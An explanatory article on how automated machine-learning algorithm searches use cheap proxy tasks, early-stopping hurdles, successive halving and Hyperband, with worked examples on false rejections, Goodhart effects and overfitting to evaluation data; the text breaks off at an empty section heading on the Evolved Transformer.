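# Cheap proxy tasks and early-stopping hurdles in automated search for machine-learning algorithms

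## How automated search tests thousands of candidate algorithms

In automated search for machine-learning algorithms, a computer program proposes learning algorithms, called candidates, tries them out and builds on the ones that work. It can search for a neural network's architecture (its layers and how they connect), the optimizer that adjusts the network's weights during training, the loss function that training reduces, or a whole learning program. Attempts go back to at least the late 1980s, as White, Safari and colleagues recount in *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), but the subject drew little attention until 2017, when Barret Zoph and Quoc Le published a search that designed competitive networks. That search used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) for three to four weeks, according to the survey by Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), also titled *Neural Architecture Search*.

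Proposing a candidate algorithm usually takes little time, but scoring it is slow because the search has to train a model with it and measure the result. In some other kinds of automated discovery, verification is so fast that the search can check every candidate in full. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a computer can verify a proposed scheme for multiplying two 4×4 matrices in about 0.7 milliseconds. Nobody has an equivalent check for a learning algorithm.

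Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, searched through 20,000 image-classifying networks at Google Brain. The search took 450 GPUs about seven days, even though it used small versions of the networks and trained each for only 25 epochs (passes through the training data). The team then enlarged the best 20 and trained those for 600 epochs. Training all 20,000 for 600 epochs would have taken the same GPUs 24 times as long, about five and a half months, even without enlarging the networks.

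Other searches test similar numbers of candidates. One run of the search behind the Lion optimizer evaluated 30,000 functions, according to *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Searches in which a large language model writes the candidates generally evaluate only tens, because the proposals are better. Even so, one such search, described in *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (2026), took about four days per task on 16 GPUs and spent most of that time evaluating candidates.

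A search through tens of thousands of candidate algorithms is practical only if testing most of them takes little compute. The target task is the one people want the algorithm to work on, and it is usually large or varied. A proxy task takes less compute, and its score stands in for the score on the target task.

### The outer loop and the inner loop

Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe their search as two nested loops. The inner loop takes one candidate and trains a model with it. The outer loop proposes candidates, collects their scores from the inner loop and selects which ones to build on. For network architectures, White and colleagues write both loops as a single formula:

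$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \operatorname{argmin}_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

Here $a$ is a candidate from the space $\mathcal{A}$ of everything the search may propose, and $w$ is the network's weights. The right-hand part is the inner loop, which finds the weights $w^*(a)$ with the lowest loss on the training data. The left-hand part is the outer loop, which finds the candidate whose trained network has the lowest loss on separate validation data. Almost all the computation happens in the inner loop, which must find or approximate $w^*(a)$ anew for every $a$.

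The formula covers one dataset, but people usually want an algorithm that also works on others. A good score on the tasks used in the search is weak evidence of that, because the search selected the algorithm for scoring well on those tasks. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the datasets used to develop an algorithm from those used to evaluate it. In one example, the search develops a loss function using feedback from two image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and the final check trains a classifier with that loss function on a third, CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 is a held-out task, meaning that it plays no part in the search. If the search score keeps rising while the score on larger held-out tasks falls, the search is meta-overfitting.

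### One cycle of evolutionary search

Many searches use an evolutionary algorithm for the outer loop, often the version that Real and colleagues used for their image classifiers. The program keeps a population of 100 trained networks, initially random ones. In each cycle it draws 25 at random and picks the one with the highest validation accuracy as the parent, a step called tournament selection. It mutates a copy of the parent by either rewiring one connection or swapping one operation for another. Then it trains this child, records its accuracy, adds it to the population and removes the oldest member.

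The mutations depend on what the candidates are made of, but the rest of the cycle stays much the same. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), by Real, Liang and colleagues, the candidates are short programs, and a mutation inserts or deletes an instruction, rewrites a whole function at random, or changes one argument of an instruction.

The search removes the oldest member of the population, even if it is also the best. If it removed the worst of each draw instead, a network with one high score could stay in the population for the entire experiment. Under removal by age, every network leaves after 100 cycles, and its design lasts only through descendants, each of which has to score well enough in its own training run.

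When the program draws 25 networks with replacement from a population of 100, the top-scoring network has about a 22 per cent chance of being included ($1 - 0.99^{25}$). Over its 100 cycles in the population, it will have about 22 children on average if no other network overtakes it, even if its top score is a mistake.

### Ways to make a test cheaper

*EcoNAS* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) lists four common ways to shrink a test for image classifiers: fewer channels in the network (a smaller model), lower image resolution, fewer training epochs, and only a sample of the training data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labelled photographs, the paper's standard setting is 36 initial channels, images of 32×32 pixels and 600 epochs. Using 8 channels cuts the computation about 16-fold, and using 8×8-pixel images cuts it about 16-fold again. These reductions multiply, so if training is also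 cut to 60 epochs, a test takes roughly 1/2,500 of the original computation.

Another way to make the data smaller is to shrink each example. *AutoML-Zero* multiplies the 3,072 numbers in each CIFAR-10 image by a random matrix, which leaves between 8 and 256 numbers to learn from. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward in a simulated environment, searches usually use an easier environment, such as balancing a pole on a cart when the target task is a set of video games.

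Some methods score candidates without training them. In one type that White and colleagues cover, the program runs a single forward pass, feeding one small batch of data through the untrained network and computing a score from the output. Elsken and colleagues describe two ways to reduce training without eliminating it. A program can extrapolate a candidate's learning curve from the first few epochs, or it can train one large network that contains all the candidates as parts and reuse its weights for each candidate.

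A candidate's full evaluation is the most compute-intensive test it receives during the search. Despite its name, it can still be a proxy task. In the image-classifier search at Google Brain, the full evaluation trained a small network for 25 epochs, and the 600-epoch runs came only after the search had ended.

A cheap test does not need to predict the score on the target task. Tournament selection compares candidates only with one another, so a test that marks them all down equally changes nothing. Elsken and colleagues make this point about shortened training, which typically underestimates performance, and they add a warning: the ranking can change dramatically when the gap between the cheap test and the full one is too wide. Researchers measure the agreement between two rankings by rank correlation. Zhou and colleagues use Spearman's version,

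$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{K(K^2 - 1)}$$

where $K$ is the number of candidates and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of candidate $i$. The value is 1 when the orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose the cheap test puts five candidates in the right order except for one pair of neighbours, which it swaps. Then $\rho$ is 0.9. It is 0.9 whether the swapped pair are the best two or the worst two, though only a swap at the top changes which candidate the search returns. Liu and colleagues take account of this when they choose among cheap tests: most of the weight goes to how well a test identifies the best few candidates, and less to correlation across the whole list.

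### Hurdles and proxy objectives

A search can use the same low-compute score in two ways. It can set a hurdle, a minimum score that a candidate must reach before the search uses more compute on it. Or it can use the score as the search objective, to choose tournament winners and the final result.

The software library hal-cgp, which evolves mathematical formulas, includes a simple hurdle in its *Minimal example for evolutionary regression using hurdles*. The program draws a million random points and measures the error of every formula on the first 100. Only formulas that pass the cutoff are tested on the remaining points. The programmer can choose the cutoff freely. The example's description puts it at the 50th percentile, but its code sets the value to 0.75.

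In the search of Co-Reyes and colleagues the hurdle sits inside the evolutionary cycle, between mutation and full evaluation. The program first trains an agent with the child algorithm in one easy environment. If the score beats a threshold, it runs the other environments and records their total as the child's score. The child joins the population either way, but a child that fails has no full score. (Hurdles came into this field in 2019 with the Evolved Transformer, a search for language-processing networks.)

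A search can also chain several hurdles. *AdaEva* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for searches in which a language model writes the candidates and each candidate is tested on a pool of practice problems. One of its two schemes follows a fixed schedule. For example, with 80 candidates competing for 10 places, a pool of 64 problems and half the candidates dropped after each round, all 80 might start on 4 problems, the best 40 would continue to 16, and the best 20 would face all 64. The other scheme has no schedule and removes a candidate once a statistical test indicates that it is inferior. Neither scheme changes how the language model writes candidates or how a candidate is scored on a single problem.

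Errors in the low-compute test can mislead the search whether the test serves as a hurdle or as a proxy objective, but a proxy objective is more dangerous. A candidate gains nothing by clearing a fixed hurdle by a wide margin, because it is then ranked by a test that uses more compute. Under a proxy objective, every increase in score counts, including increases that come from a flaw in the test. Mutation and selection over thousands of cycles will find such flaws if they exist.

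Liu and colleagues show the danger of optimising a predicted score. They trained a model to predict how brightly variants of green fluorescent protein glow, using variants close to the natural one, then ran a search to maximise the prediction. As the search moved away from the training examples, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. Their own system, Janus, uses low-compute predictions only to prioritise candidates waiting for the real test. A candidate must have a real score before it can become a parent or count as the best so far.

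### A toy example

A problem from Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, is small enough to work through by hand. Picture training as a descent into a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor, with random noise in every reading of the slope. Let $h$ be the curvature in one direction, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise and $A$ the expected squared distance from the lowest point. For plain gradient descent, their first theorem reduces to a rule for how one update with step size $\alpha$ changes $A$:

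$$A_{\text{new}} = (1 - \alpha h)^2 A + (\alpha h \sigma)^2$$

The loss, measured from its lowest achievable value, is half the sum of $hA$ over the directions. In an example with two directions, the one across the valley has $h = 1$, $\sigma = 1$ and an initial $A$ of 1. The one along the floor has $h = 0.01$, no noise and an initial $A$ of 100. Each contributes 0.5, so the loss starts at 1.

The candidates are schedules of step sizes. The target task is a run of 200 updates, and the proxy task is a run of 10. One candidate uses steps of 0.1 throughout. Another uses steps of 1.0 for the first 150 updates and 0.1 for the last 50.

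| Candidate | Loss after 10 updates | Loss after 200 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps throughout (0.1) | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Large steps (1.0), then small (0.1) | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Constant step with the best 10-update loss (0.18) | 0.54 | 0.29 |

Large steps make progress along the valley floor, but noise makes them bounce from side to side, which adds 0.5 to the loss for as long as the large steps continue. Small steps stop the bouncing almost immediately but then make little progress along the floor. After ten updates, the effect of the bouncing is visible, but the progress made by large steps is not.

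If the search uses the 10-update test as a hurdle and drops every candidate with a loss above 0.8, it drops the large-step schedule, which would have been by far the best of the three. This is a false rejection, where a hurdle removes a candidate that would have done well on the target task. The small-step schedule is a false pass, a candidate that clears the cheap test but does badly on the target task. The search needs one run of 200 updates to find out how poor that schedule is. A looser limit of 0.95 would let both schedules through, and the long run would then rank them correctly, but the search would have to do more long runs.

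If the objective is the loss after 10 updates, the small-step schedule beats the large-step one in every tournament where they meet, and no later test corrects the result. More search helps little. Even if the outer loop finds the best constant step for the short test, about 0.18, that schedule ends the long run with nearly six times the loss of the rejected large-step schedule.

A different short test would help. With 50 small steps added to the end of each 10-update run, the large-step schedule reaches a lower loss than the small-step one, 0.40 against 0.47. Wu and colleagues found the same in a version with 1,000 dimensions, where short tests that ended with a decaying step size favoured larger steps. The longer test takes 60 updates, less than a third of the full run, but designing it requires knowing beforehand what the 10-update test misses.

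## What a hurdle saves, what it wrongly rejects and what it favours

Let a hurdle test cost $h$ per candidate and a full evaluation cost $f$, and let a share $p$ of the candidates pass. A search that fully evaluates all $N$ candidates spends $Nf$. With the hurdle in place, all $N$ take the cheap test and only $pN$ go on to the full evaluation, so the search spends $N(h + pf)$. The speed-up is the ratio of the two costs:

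$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{Nf}{N(h + pf)} = \frac{1}{h/f + p}$$

If the hurdle takes 5 per cent of the compute of a full evaluation and a quarter of the candidates pass, the speed-up is 1/(0.05 + 0.25), or about 3.3. Halving the hurdle's compute would raise the speed-up only to 3.6, while halving the share of candidates that pass would raise it to 5.7. The speed-up stays below $f/h$, here 20, however strict the hurdle is, because every candidate has to be tested on it.

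In some searches the proxy test is the start of the full run, and the program can resume a candidate where it paused. Survivors then need only $f - h$ more, and the speed-up in the example rises to 3.5. The speed-up falls if survivors take longer to train than the average candidate, as they would if larger networks tended to score better.

The formula is based on how many candidates pass the hurdle, regardless of their quality. A hurdle that passed a random quarter of them would give the same speed-up of 3.3 but would reject, on average, three quarters of the best ones.

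### A model of the errors

Suppose each candidate has a cheap score $X$ and a true score $T$, which is what it would get on the target task. Rescale both to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and assume that they are jointly normal with correlation $r$. Then

$$T = rX + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,Z$$

where $Z$ is normal noise independent of $X$. A hurdle that passes the top 10 per cent has its cutoff at $X = 1.28$. The average cheap score above that cutoff is 1.75 (the height of the normal curve at 1.28, divided by 0.10), so the survivors' average true score is about $1.75r$.

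The same model gives the chance of a false rejection. A candidate with true score $t$ has a cheap score that varies around $rt$ with standard deviation $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, so it passes with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{rt - 1.28}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A candidate at the true 99th percentile has $t = 2.33$. If $r$ is 0.5, its expected cheap score is 1.16, just short of the cutoff, and it passes about 45 per cent of the time. The last column of the table multiplies the chance of passing by the speed-up for $h/f = 0.05$ and $p = 0.10$, which is 6.7.

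| Correlation $r$ | Survivors' average true score | Chance that a 99th-percentile candidate passes | Such candidates passed per unit of compute (no hurdle = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 27% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 45% | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 69% | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.58 | 97% | 6.5 |

A hurdle is worse than no hurdle if its scores don't correlate with the final scores. At a correlation of $r = 0.5$, the search wrongly rejects more than half of its 99th-percentile candidates, but it still finds three times as many of them as it would without a hurdle for the same compute, because it can test 6.7 times as many candidates. A high rate of false rejection is therefore not by itself an argument against a hurdle. False rejections matter most when the search cannot easily replace the lost candidates, for example when a language model writes only a few dozen.

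False passes are as common as false rejections in this model. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 pass, and at $r = 0.5$ only about 32 of those belong to the true top 100. The other 68 passed by luck, while the hurdle rejected 68 members of the true top 100.

In practice, the correlation between early and final scores can be lower than 0.5 if the test is short. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) compares these scores in runs where a language model searches for solutions to a problem. Across 12 model-problem pairs, the rank correlation between the best score after 10 per cent of the run and the final best score ranged from 0 to 0.474. After 50 per cent of the run, it exceeded 0.70 in 11 of the 12 pairs.

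The earlier checkpoint can still be the better hurdle because it saves more compute. If the search resumes only the top tenth of runs, stopping at 10 per cent gives a speed-up of 5.3, and stopping at 50 per cent gives 1.8. In the normal model, the early checkpoint at its best correlation finds about 2.2 times as many 99th-percentile runs per unit of compute as no hurdle would, while the halfway checkpoint at $r = 0.7$ finds 1.25 times as many. But at its worst correlation, zero, the early checkpoint finds about half as many as no hurdle, and nobody knows the correlation for a new problem in advance.

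### What else the hurdle selects

So far the error in the cheap score has been noise. In the valley example of the previous section it was a property of the candidate: schedules with small steps looked good after ten updates because they settled quickly. The model can include this. Let $Q$ be a candidate's general quality and $E$ an independent trait such as fast early learning, both with standard deviation 1, and let the cheap score be

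$$X = \frac{Q + E}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The correlation of $X$ with each ingredient is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. Keeping the top 10 per cent therefore raises average quality by $0.71 \times 1.75 \approx 1.24$ standard deviations. It raises fast early learning by the same amount, because the cheap score does not separate the two.

If early speed makes no difference on the target task, the search wastes half of its selection. If early speed does harm, so that the true score is $Q - kE$, the hurdle changes the average true score by $1.24(1 - k)$. The gain is zero at $k = 1$, and for larger $k$ the survivors are worse on average than the initial candidates.

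This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking a goal once people optimise for the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms, two of which can arise from selection alone. Its basic model of selection is a hurdle that keeps every state whose measured value is at least $c$.

In the regressional form, the measure equals the goal plus an error, so selecting for high values of the measure also selects for high values of the error. This is unavoidable with any imperfect measure, but it is fairly mild. In the normal model, a candidate with proxy score $x$ has an expected true score of $rx$, which keeps rising with $x$ as long as $r$ is positive. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the form that seems easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics can discount a high score by the right amount. However,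 the discount doesn't change which candidates pass a hurdle, because multiplying every score by the same $r$ leaves them in the same order.

In the extremal form, which is harder to anticipate, the relation between measure and goal holds for ordinary candidates but fails for extreme ones. This happens either because the data used to fit the relation covered too narrow a range or because a different process takes over beyond some point. The fluorescent-protein search in the previous section failed this way.

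Evolution turns the mild form into the severe one. If children inherit both traits fully and mutation restores the variety each generation, ten rounds at the 10 per cent hurdle move the population by 12 standard deviations in $E$. A researcher who measured $r$ on the initial, random candidates has no data about designs that far from the starting population. Real inheritance is less complete, so the population drifts in the same direction but more slowly.

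The normal model also leaves out rare, very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether over-optimising a measure is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. Harm is more likely when the tail is long. In a search, a long tail could come from a bug in the proxy task that gives a few candidates enormous scores.

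### Why false rejections stay hidden

A bad candidate that passes the hurdle goes on to the full evaluation. If that evaluation is a test on the target task, the candidate scores low there and the search has wasted one evaluation's worth of compute. If the full evaluation is itself a proxy task, some bad candidates pass it too. A good candidate that the hurdle rejects leaves only a low score at the hurdle, just as a bad one does. Making the later tests more thorough doesn't help, because they run only on candidates that passed. The log of an ordinary search can therefore contain evidence of how often the hurdle passed bad candidates, but not of how often it rejected good ones.

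In an evolutionary search, rejecting a candidate also removes its potential descendants. If a good design is five mutations away and every design on the path must clear the hurdle, a 45 per cent chance at each step gives a $0.45^5$, or about 2 per cent, chance of passing all five. A 97 per cent chance at each step gives 86 per cent. These pass rates are for 99th-percentile candidates, and intermediate designs are usually worse than the design they lead to. At $r = 0.5$, a candidate one standard deviation above the average passes only 18 per cent of the time.

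Multiplying the probabilities assumes that errors are independent, which is too pessimistic for some lineages. Children resemble their parents, so a family of fast starters that passes once will probably pass again. In a family of slow starters, the same mutation can arise many times and be rejected each time, because the test systematically underestimates slow starters.

### Successive halving

Successive halving rejects candidates over several rounds instead of at a single cutoff. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, took the procedure from earlier work on noisy choices and applied it to hyperparameters, the settings of a learning algorithm such as its step size. Successive halving divides a fixed budget equally among the rounds. In each round, it trains all remaining candidates for the same time, then drops the worse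 half.

With 8 candidates and a budget of 24 epochs there are three rounds of 8 epochs each:

1. All 8 candidates train for 1 epoch, and the best 4 stay.
2. Those 4 train for 2 more epochs, and the best 2 stay.
3. The last 2 train for 4 more epochs, and the better one wins.

The winner has trained for 7 epochs. Training all eight candidates for that long would take 56 epochs, so the hurdles cut total training by a factor of 2.3. A candidate that ranks fifth after one epoch is eliminated, even if it would have been the best after seven.

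Jamieson and Talwalkar prove that the procedure returns the best candidate if the budget is large enough. Let $\nu_i$ be the loss that candidate $i$ eventually settles at, numbered so that $\nu_1$ is the lowest. Let $\bar\gamma(t)$ be a bound on how far any candidate's loss can still be from its final value after $t$ epochs. Once $\bar\gamma(t)$ is less than half the gap between two final losses, the current order of those two candidates must be their final order. Let $\tau_i$ be the first epoch at which the bound has shrunk to half the gap between candidate $i$ and the best one. The sufficient budget for $n$ candidates is then anything above

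$$z = 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil \cdot \max_{2 \le i \le n} \, i\,(1 + \tau_i)$$

Suppose the eight candidates have final losses of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.8, and $\bar\gamma(t) = 1/t$. Telling the best candidate from the runner-up takes 20 epochs of training for each, and the formula gives a budget of $z = 2 \times 3 \times 42 = 252$ epochs, so the 24-epoch run above has no guarantee. Dividing the budget equally among the eight would need only 160 epochs for the same guarantee, so the theory gives no reason to prefer halving with so few candidates. The advantage of halving grows with the number of candidates. In the paper's example with evenly spaced losses, equal division needs $n/(4\log_2 n)$ times the budget of halving, which is 1 for 16 candidates and about 26 for 1,024.

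The guarantee requires that each candidate's loss settle at a limit, that the losses not depend on which candidates the search chooses to train, and that the budget exceed $z$. Nobody can calculate $z$ in practice, because $\bar\gamma$ is unknown. One candidate that starts slowly is enough to make $\bar\gamma$ large. Jamieson and Talwalkar conclude that without a known rate of convergence, a search can never confirm or rule out that a candidate is the best.

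They do offer a fallback guarantee that bounds how much worse the chosen candidate can be than the best one. For the eight candidates and 24 epochs, that bound is 6, compared with 0.67 for equal division. Neither bound is very informative when the final losses differ by at most 0.7.

The theorem also concerns the final loss on the task the candidates are trained on. If that is a proxy task, successive halving can work perfectly and return the candidate that is best on the proxy, which may not be the best on the target task.

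In experiments, the method did much better than its guarantees. On 100 settings of a support vector machine, a type of classifier, it reached the same low error more than ten times as fast as equal division. On a film-rating problem, equal division took two to eight times as long.

### Hyperband

Successive halving needs to know how many candidates to start with. For a fixed budget, the user can try many candidates briefly or a few at length, and the right choice depends on the same unknown $\bar\gamma$. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, avoid the choice by running successive halving several times with different starting numbers. They call each run a bracket. In their worked example the longest training is 81 epochs and each round keeps a third of the candidates:

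| Bracket | Candidates at the start | Epochs before the first cut | Later rounds (candidates × epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most aggressive | 81 | 1 | 27 × 3, 9 × 9, 3 × 27, 1 × 81 |
| | 27 | 3 | 9 × 9, 3 × 27, 1 × 81 |
| | 9 | 9 | 3 × 27, 1 × 81 |
| | 6 | 27 | 2 × 81 |
| No early stopping | 5 | 81 | none |

If every round trains from scratch, the most aggressive bracket takes 405 epochs, while training its 81 candidates in full would take 6,561, a speed-up of 16. All five brackets together take 1,701 epochs for 128 candidates, a speed-up of about 6. The less aggressive brackets reduce the speed-up but protect some designs that start slowly. In the most aggressive bracket, a design that falls behind for 20 epochs and then overtakes the rest must survive cuts after 1, 3 and 9 epochs, when it still looks bad. The two least aggressive brackets make no cuts before it has caught up, but only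 11 of the 128 candidates start there.

Li and colleagues prove that Hyperband needs only a logarithmic factor more compute than successive halving with the best starting number of candidates. The proof again requires that losses settle at a limit, and also that candidates are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. An evolutionary search breaks the second condition because each child is a modified copy of a survivor.

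Hyperband was 6 to 70 times faster than random search in experiments. In most of them, the most aggressive bracket alone would have done even better, and Li and colleagues consider aggressive early stopping generally safe for neural networks. They list as an open problem the case where the better models converge much more slowly.

Later work on hyperparameters supports the optimistic reading. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (Egele, Mohr and colleagues, 2024) drew 200 random hyperparameter settings for a simple neural network, trained each for one epoch and then trained the best three to convergence. This often lost little accuracy, and successive halving did little or no better than stopping every candidate after a fixed number of epochs. If a full run takes 100 epochs, the one-epoch rule has $h/f = 0.01$ and $p = 0.015$, which gives a speed-up of 40.

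All of those candidates were fully connected networks trained in much the same way, so it isn't surprising that the early leaders tended to stay ahead. A search over whole learning algorithms compares candidates that differ far more. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) showed in *LCDB 1.1* that even among standard classifiers, successive halving finds the best one less often when their learning curves cross.

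### Auditing the rejected candidates

To measure false rejections, a researcher has to evaluate some candidates that failed the hurdle. The simplest way is to run the full evaluation on a random sample of them, using the target task if compute allows, and count how many would have ranked among the best.

The search with 1,000 candidates, a hurdle at the top 10 per cent and $h/f = 0.05$ uses as much compute as 150 full evaluations. Auditing 50 rejected candidates raises that to 200 and lowers the speed-up from 6.7 to 5. If $r$ is 0.5, about four of the 50 should belong to the true top 100. If exactly four do, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the number wrongly rejected is roughly 20 to 170 of the 900. If none do, up to about 50 could still have been wrongly rejected.

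A small audit therefore gives a rough rate but is poor at finding the rare outstanding candidate. At $r = 0.5$, about five of the true top ten fail the hurdle, and a sample of 50 has only a one-in-four chance of including any of them. Sampling only near misses would exclude slow starters that are far from the cutoff, though it might seem more efficient.

The audit also corrects the estimate of $r$, the correlation between cheap and full scores. Survivors have a narrow range of cheap scores, so the correlation is weaker among them than among all candidates. In the normal model, when the hurdle passes the top 10 per cent, a true correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.23 among survivors. Adding a random sample of rejected candidates, each weighted by the number of candidates it represents, restores the full range.

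A finding that no good candidates were lost should be read carefully, because an audit will show few false rejections if the full evaluation it relies on can't separate good candidates from mediocre ones. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) studies how to choose the best of several coding agents when each test costs money. Successive halving reached the paper's selection target on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, for 6.55 per cent of the cost of testing everything. In a separate SWE-bench experiment with a 25 per cent budget, a rule that stops testing once the predicted improvements look small cut budget use by 16.1 percentage points but lowered the selection score from 0.756 to 0.614. On benchmarks that barely separated the agents, stopping early seemed to do almost no harm.

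The audit covers only candidates that the search proposed, so it misses any descendants that rejected candidates would have had. To account for those, the researcher has to run a second search without the hurdle, using the same total compute, and compare what the two searches find.

### A general stopping rule, replayed and run live

Arza, Le Goff and Hart (2023), in *Generalized Early Stopping in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, made both kinds of check. Their candidates are controllers for simulated robots and video games rather than learning algorithms, and testing one means letting it act for a fixed time. Their rule compares the score so far, $f_t$, of a new candidate $\theta$ with the record of the best candidate yet, $\theta^*$. After a grace period of $g$ steps, it stops the new candidate at step $t$ if

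$$\max\{f_t(\theta), f_{t-g}(\theta)\} < \min\{f_t(\theta^*), f_{t-g}(\theta^*)\}$$

For a score that only rises, this means the new candidate's score is now lower than the best candidate's was $g$ steps earlier. The rule needs no knowledge of the task, and it saved up to 75 per cent of the computation time.

For the replay, Arza and colleagues ran searches on ten tasks without the rule, recorded every score at every step, and then worked out which candidates the rule would have stopped. The audit is complete because every rejected candidate has a full score. With the grace period set to 20 per cent of the maximum time, the rule would have kept the best solution more than 80 per cent of the time on all but two of the tasks. With no grace period, it would probably have lost the best solution.

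A replay assumes that the rule would not have changed which candidates the search proposed, so the rule was also tested in live searches. A grace period of 20 per cent did not worsen the final result on any task. At 5 per cent, some searches were faster, but performance on a swimming-robot task collapsed.

Their experiments also show that a stopping rule can change what the search rewards. In one task, simulated creatures had to move as far to the right as possible. The task's designers had added a hurdle that ended the test of any creature whose position at time $t$ was at or below $0.04t$. This cut the search from about three hours to 30 minutes, but it also stopped slow creatures that would eventually have gone far, so the search rewarded speed instead of distance. With the general rule, the search took about 45 minutes and the goal stayed the same.

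When scores fall over time, stopping early can make a bad candidate score better than a good one. In a task where a controller must swing up a pendulum, every step adds a penalty. A controller that does nothing gets the worst penalty, 16.27 per step, but it stops accumulating penalties when the rule ends its test early. With a grace period of 5 per cent, its total penalty is about a third of that of a decent controller that runs to the end. Arza and colleagues therefore let only fully tested candidates count as the best found. The evolutionary algorithm still uses the misleading scores, although in their pendulum runs the search was faster with the rule than without it. Arza and colleagues expect the rule to fail where the reward is deceptive, as in a maze that scores a robot by its straight-line distance from the exit, because the search there has to keep low-scoring candidates to reach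 the best ones.

*Early-Stopping Thresholds for ES-HyperNEAT* (2026) uses the replay method on a system that evolves neural networks through an indirect encoding. The rule would have saved 41.6 per cent of the compute, and the false rejections the paper identifies were slow starters. Early scores are unusually informative in this system because most runs either learn or stay at random guessing, and the starting conditions largely determine which. Compared with Hyperband, the rule used 64 per cent less compute and produced better candidates on average, but Hyperband's best candidate was slightly better. The best candidate's score matters more than the average because the search returns its best candidate.

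### Overfitting to the full evaluation

An audit takes the full evaluation as its standard, but that score can also become unreliable if the search uses it often enough. *A Note on Generalization Loss When Evolving Adaptive Pattern Recognition Systems* (Igel, 2013) identifies three ways an evolved classifier can lose accuracy on new data. The classifier can overfit to the training data. The search can overfit to the evaluation data, because it uses the same examples to select parents in every generation. The final selection can overfit to the data used to choose the winner.

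A standard bound shows how the number of candidates matters. For a fixed set of $H$ classifiers and $\ell$ evaluation examples, the probability that any measured error rate is off by $\epsilon$ or more is at most

$$2He^{-2\epsilon^2 \ell}$$

With 10,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one classifier and 2.6 points for the worst case among 20,000 classifiers fixed in advance. An evolving search chooses later candidates in response to earlier scores, so $H$ has to include every candidate it might have produced, and the margin is wider.

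Igel tested this on a problem simple enough to calculate the true error exactly. An evolutionary algorithm chose among 500 features for a classifier, with 100 candidates per generation, 500 generations and 2,000 examples in all. The score used for selection kept improving. The true error of the best candidate fell in the early generations and then rose again. Using cross-validation, which rotates the examples between training and evaluation, delayed the rise but did not prevent it. (Meta-overfitting, which appears in the search behind the Lion optimizer, is a similar effect with whole tasks in place of examples.)

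After about 50 to 100 generations, it was better to choose the winner with 100 examples that the search had never used. This worked best when choosing only among candidates that had been the best of some generation. Choosing among all candidates gave a much worse result early on, because with so many to compare, some did well on those 100 examples by luck. When Igel drew new evaluation data for every generation, the overfitting disappeared, and taking the candidate with the best search score beat choosing with the 100 reserved examples.

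## The Evolved Transformer: longer training for candidates that start well

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) used evolutionary search to look for a better version of the Transformer, the 2017 architecture that underlies today's large language models. The target task was English-to-German translation, with 4.5 million sentence pairs as training data. Training one Transformer to its peak performance took about 300,000 steps (updates of the network's weights), or 10 hours on a single TPU, Google's machine-learning chip. Searches for image classifiers could use CIFAR-10, which took about two hours per network and was a good proxy for the larger ImageNet dataset. For translation, So and colleagues tried using a fraction of the data and various forms of aggressive early stopping, but found no proxy task that adequately predicted how a candidate would do in a full run.

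They therefore searched on the translation task itself and gave longer training runs to the candidates that did well in shorter ones. They called the method progressive dynamic hurdles.

### How the hurdles work

The search started from the Transformer and kept a population of 100 networks. It chose each parent by tournament selection, taking the fittest of 30 networks drawn from the population. The child replaced the least fit of another 30, rather than the oldest member. A network's fitness was the negative logarithm of its perplexity on validation data. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's predictions of the next piece of text are, so lower is better. A perplexity of 4.5 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 4.5 equally likely options.

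In the searches that tested the method, the procedure was:

1. Create 1,000 candidates and train each for 30,000 steps, about an hour.
2. Set the first hurdle at the mean fitness of the current population.
3. Create 1,000 more candidates and train each for 30,000 steps. Those above the hurdle train for another 30,000, and the new score replaces the old one.
4. Set the second hurdle at the mean fitness of the population members that have trained for 60,000 steps.
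5. Continue in the same way, adding a hurdle after every 1,000 candidates, until the last 1,000 can train for up to 180,000 steps.

Once the search sets a hurdle, the hurdle doesn't change (AutoML-Zero later used one that changes with the population). Successive halving ranks a fixed batch of candidates against one another, but this search compares each candidate's score with a fixed threshold, so it can judge a candidate as soon as its short run ends.

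### Comparing candidates with unequal training

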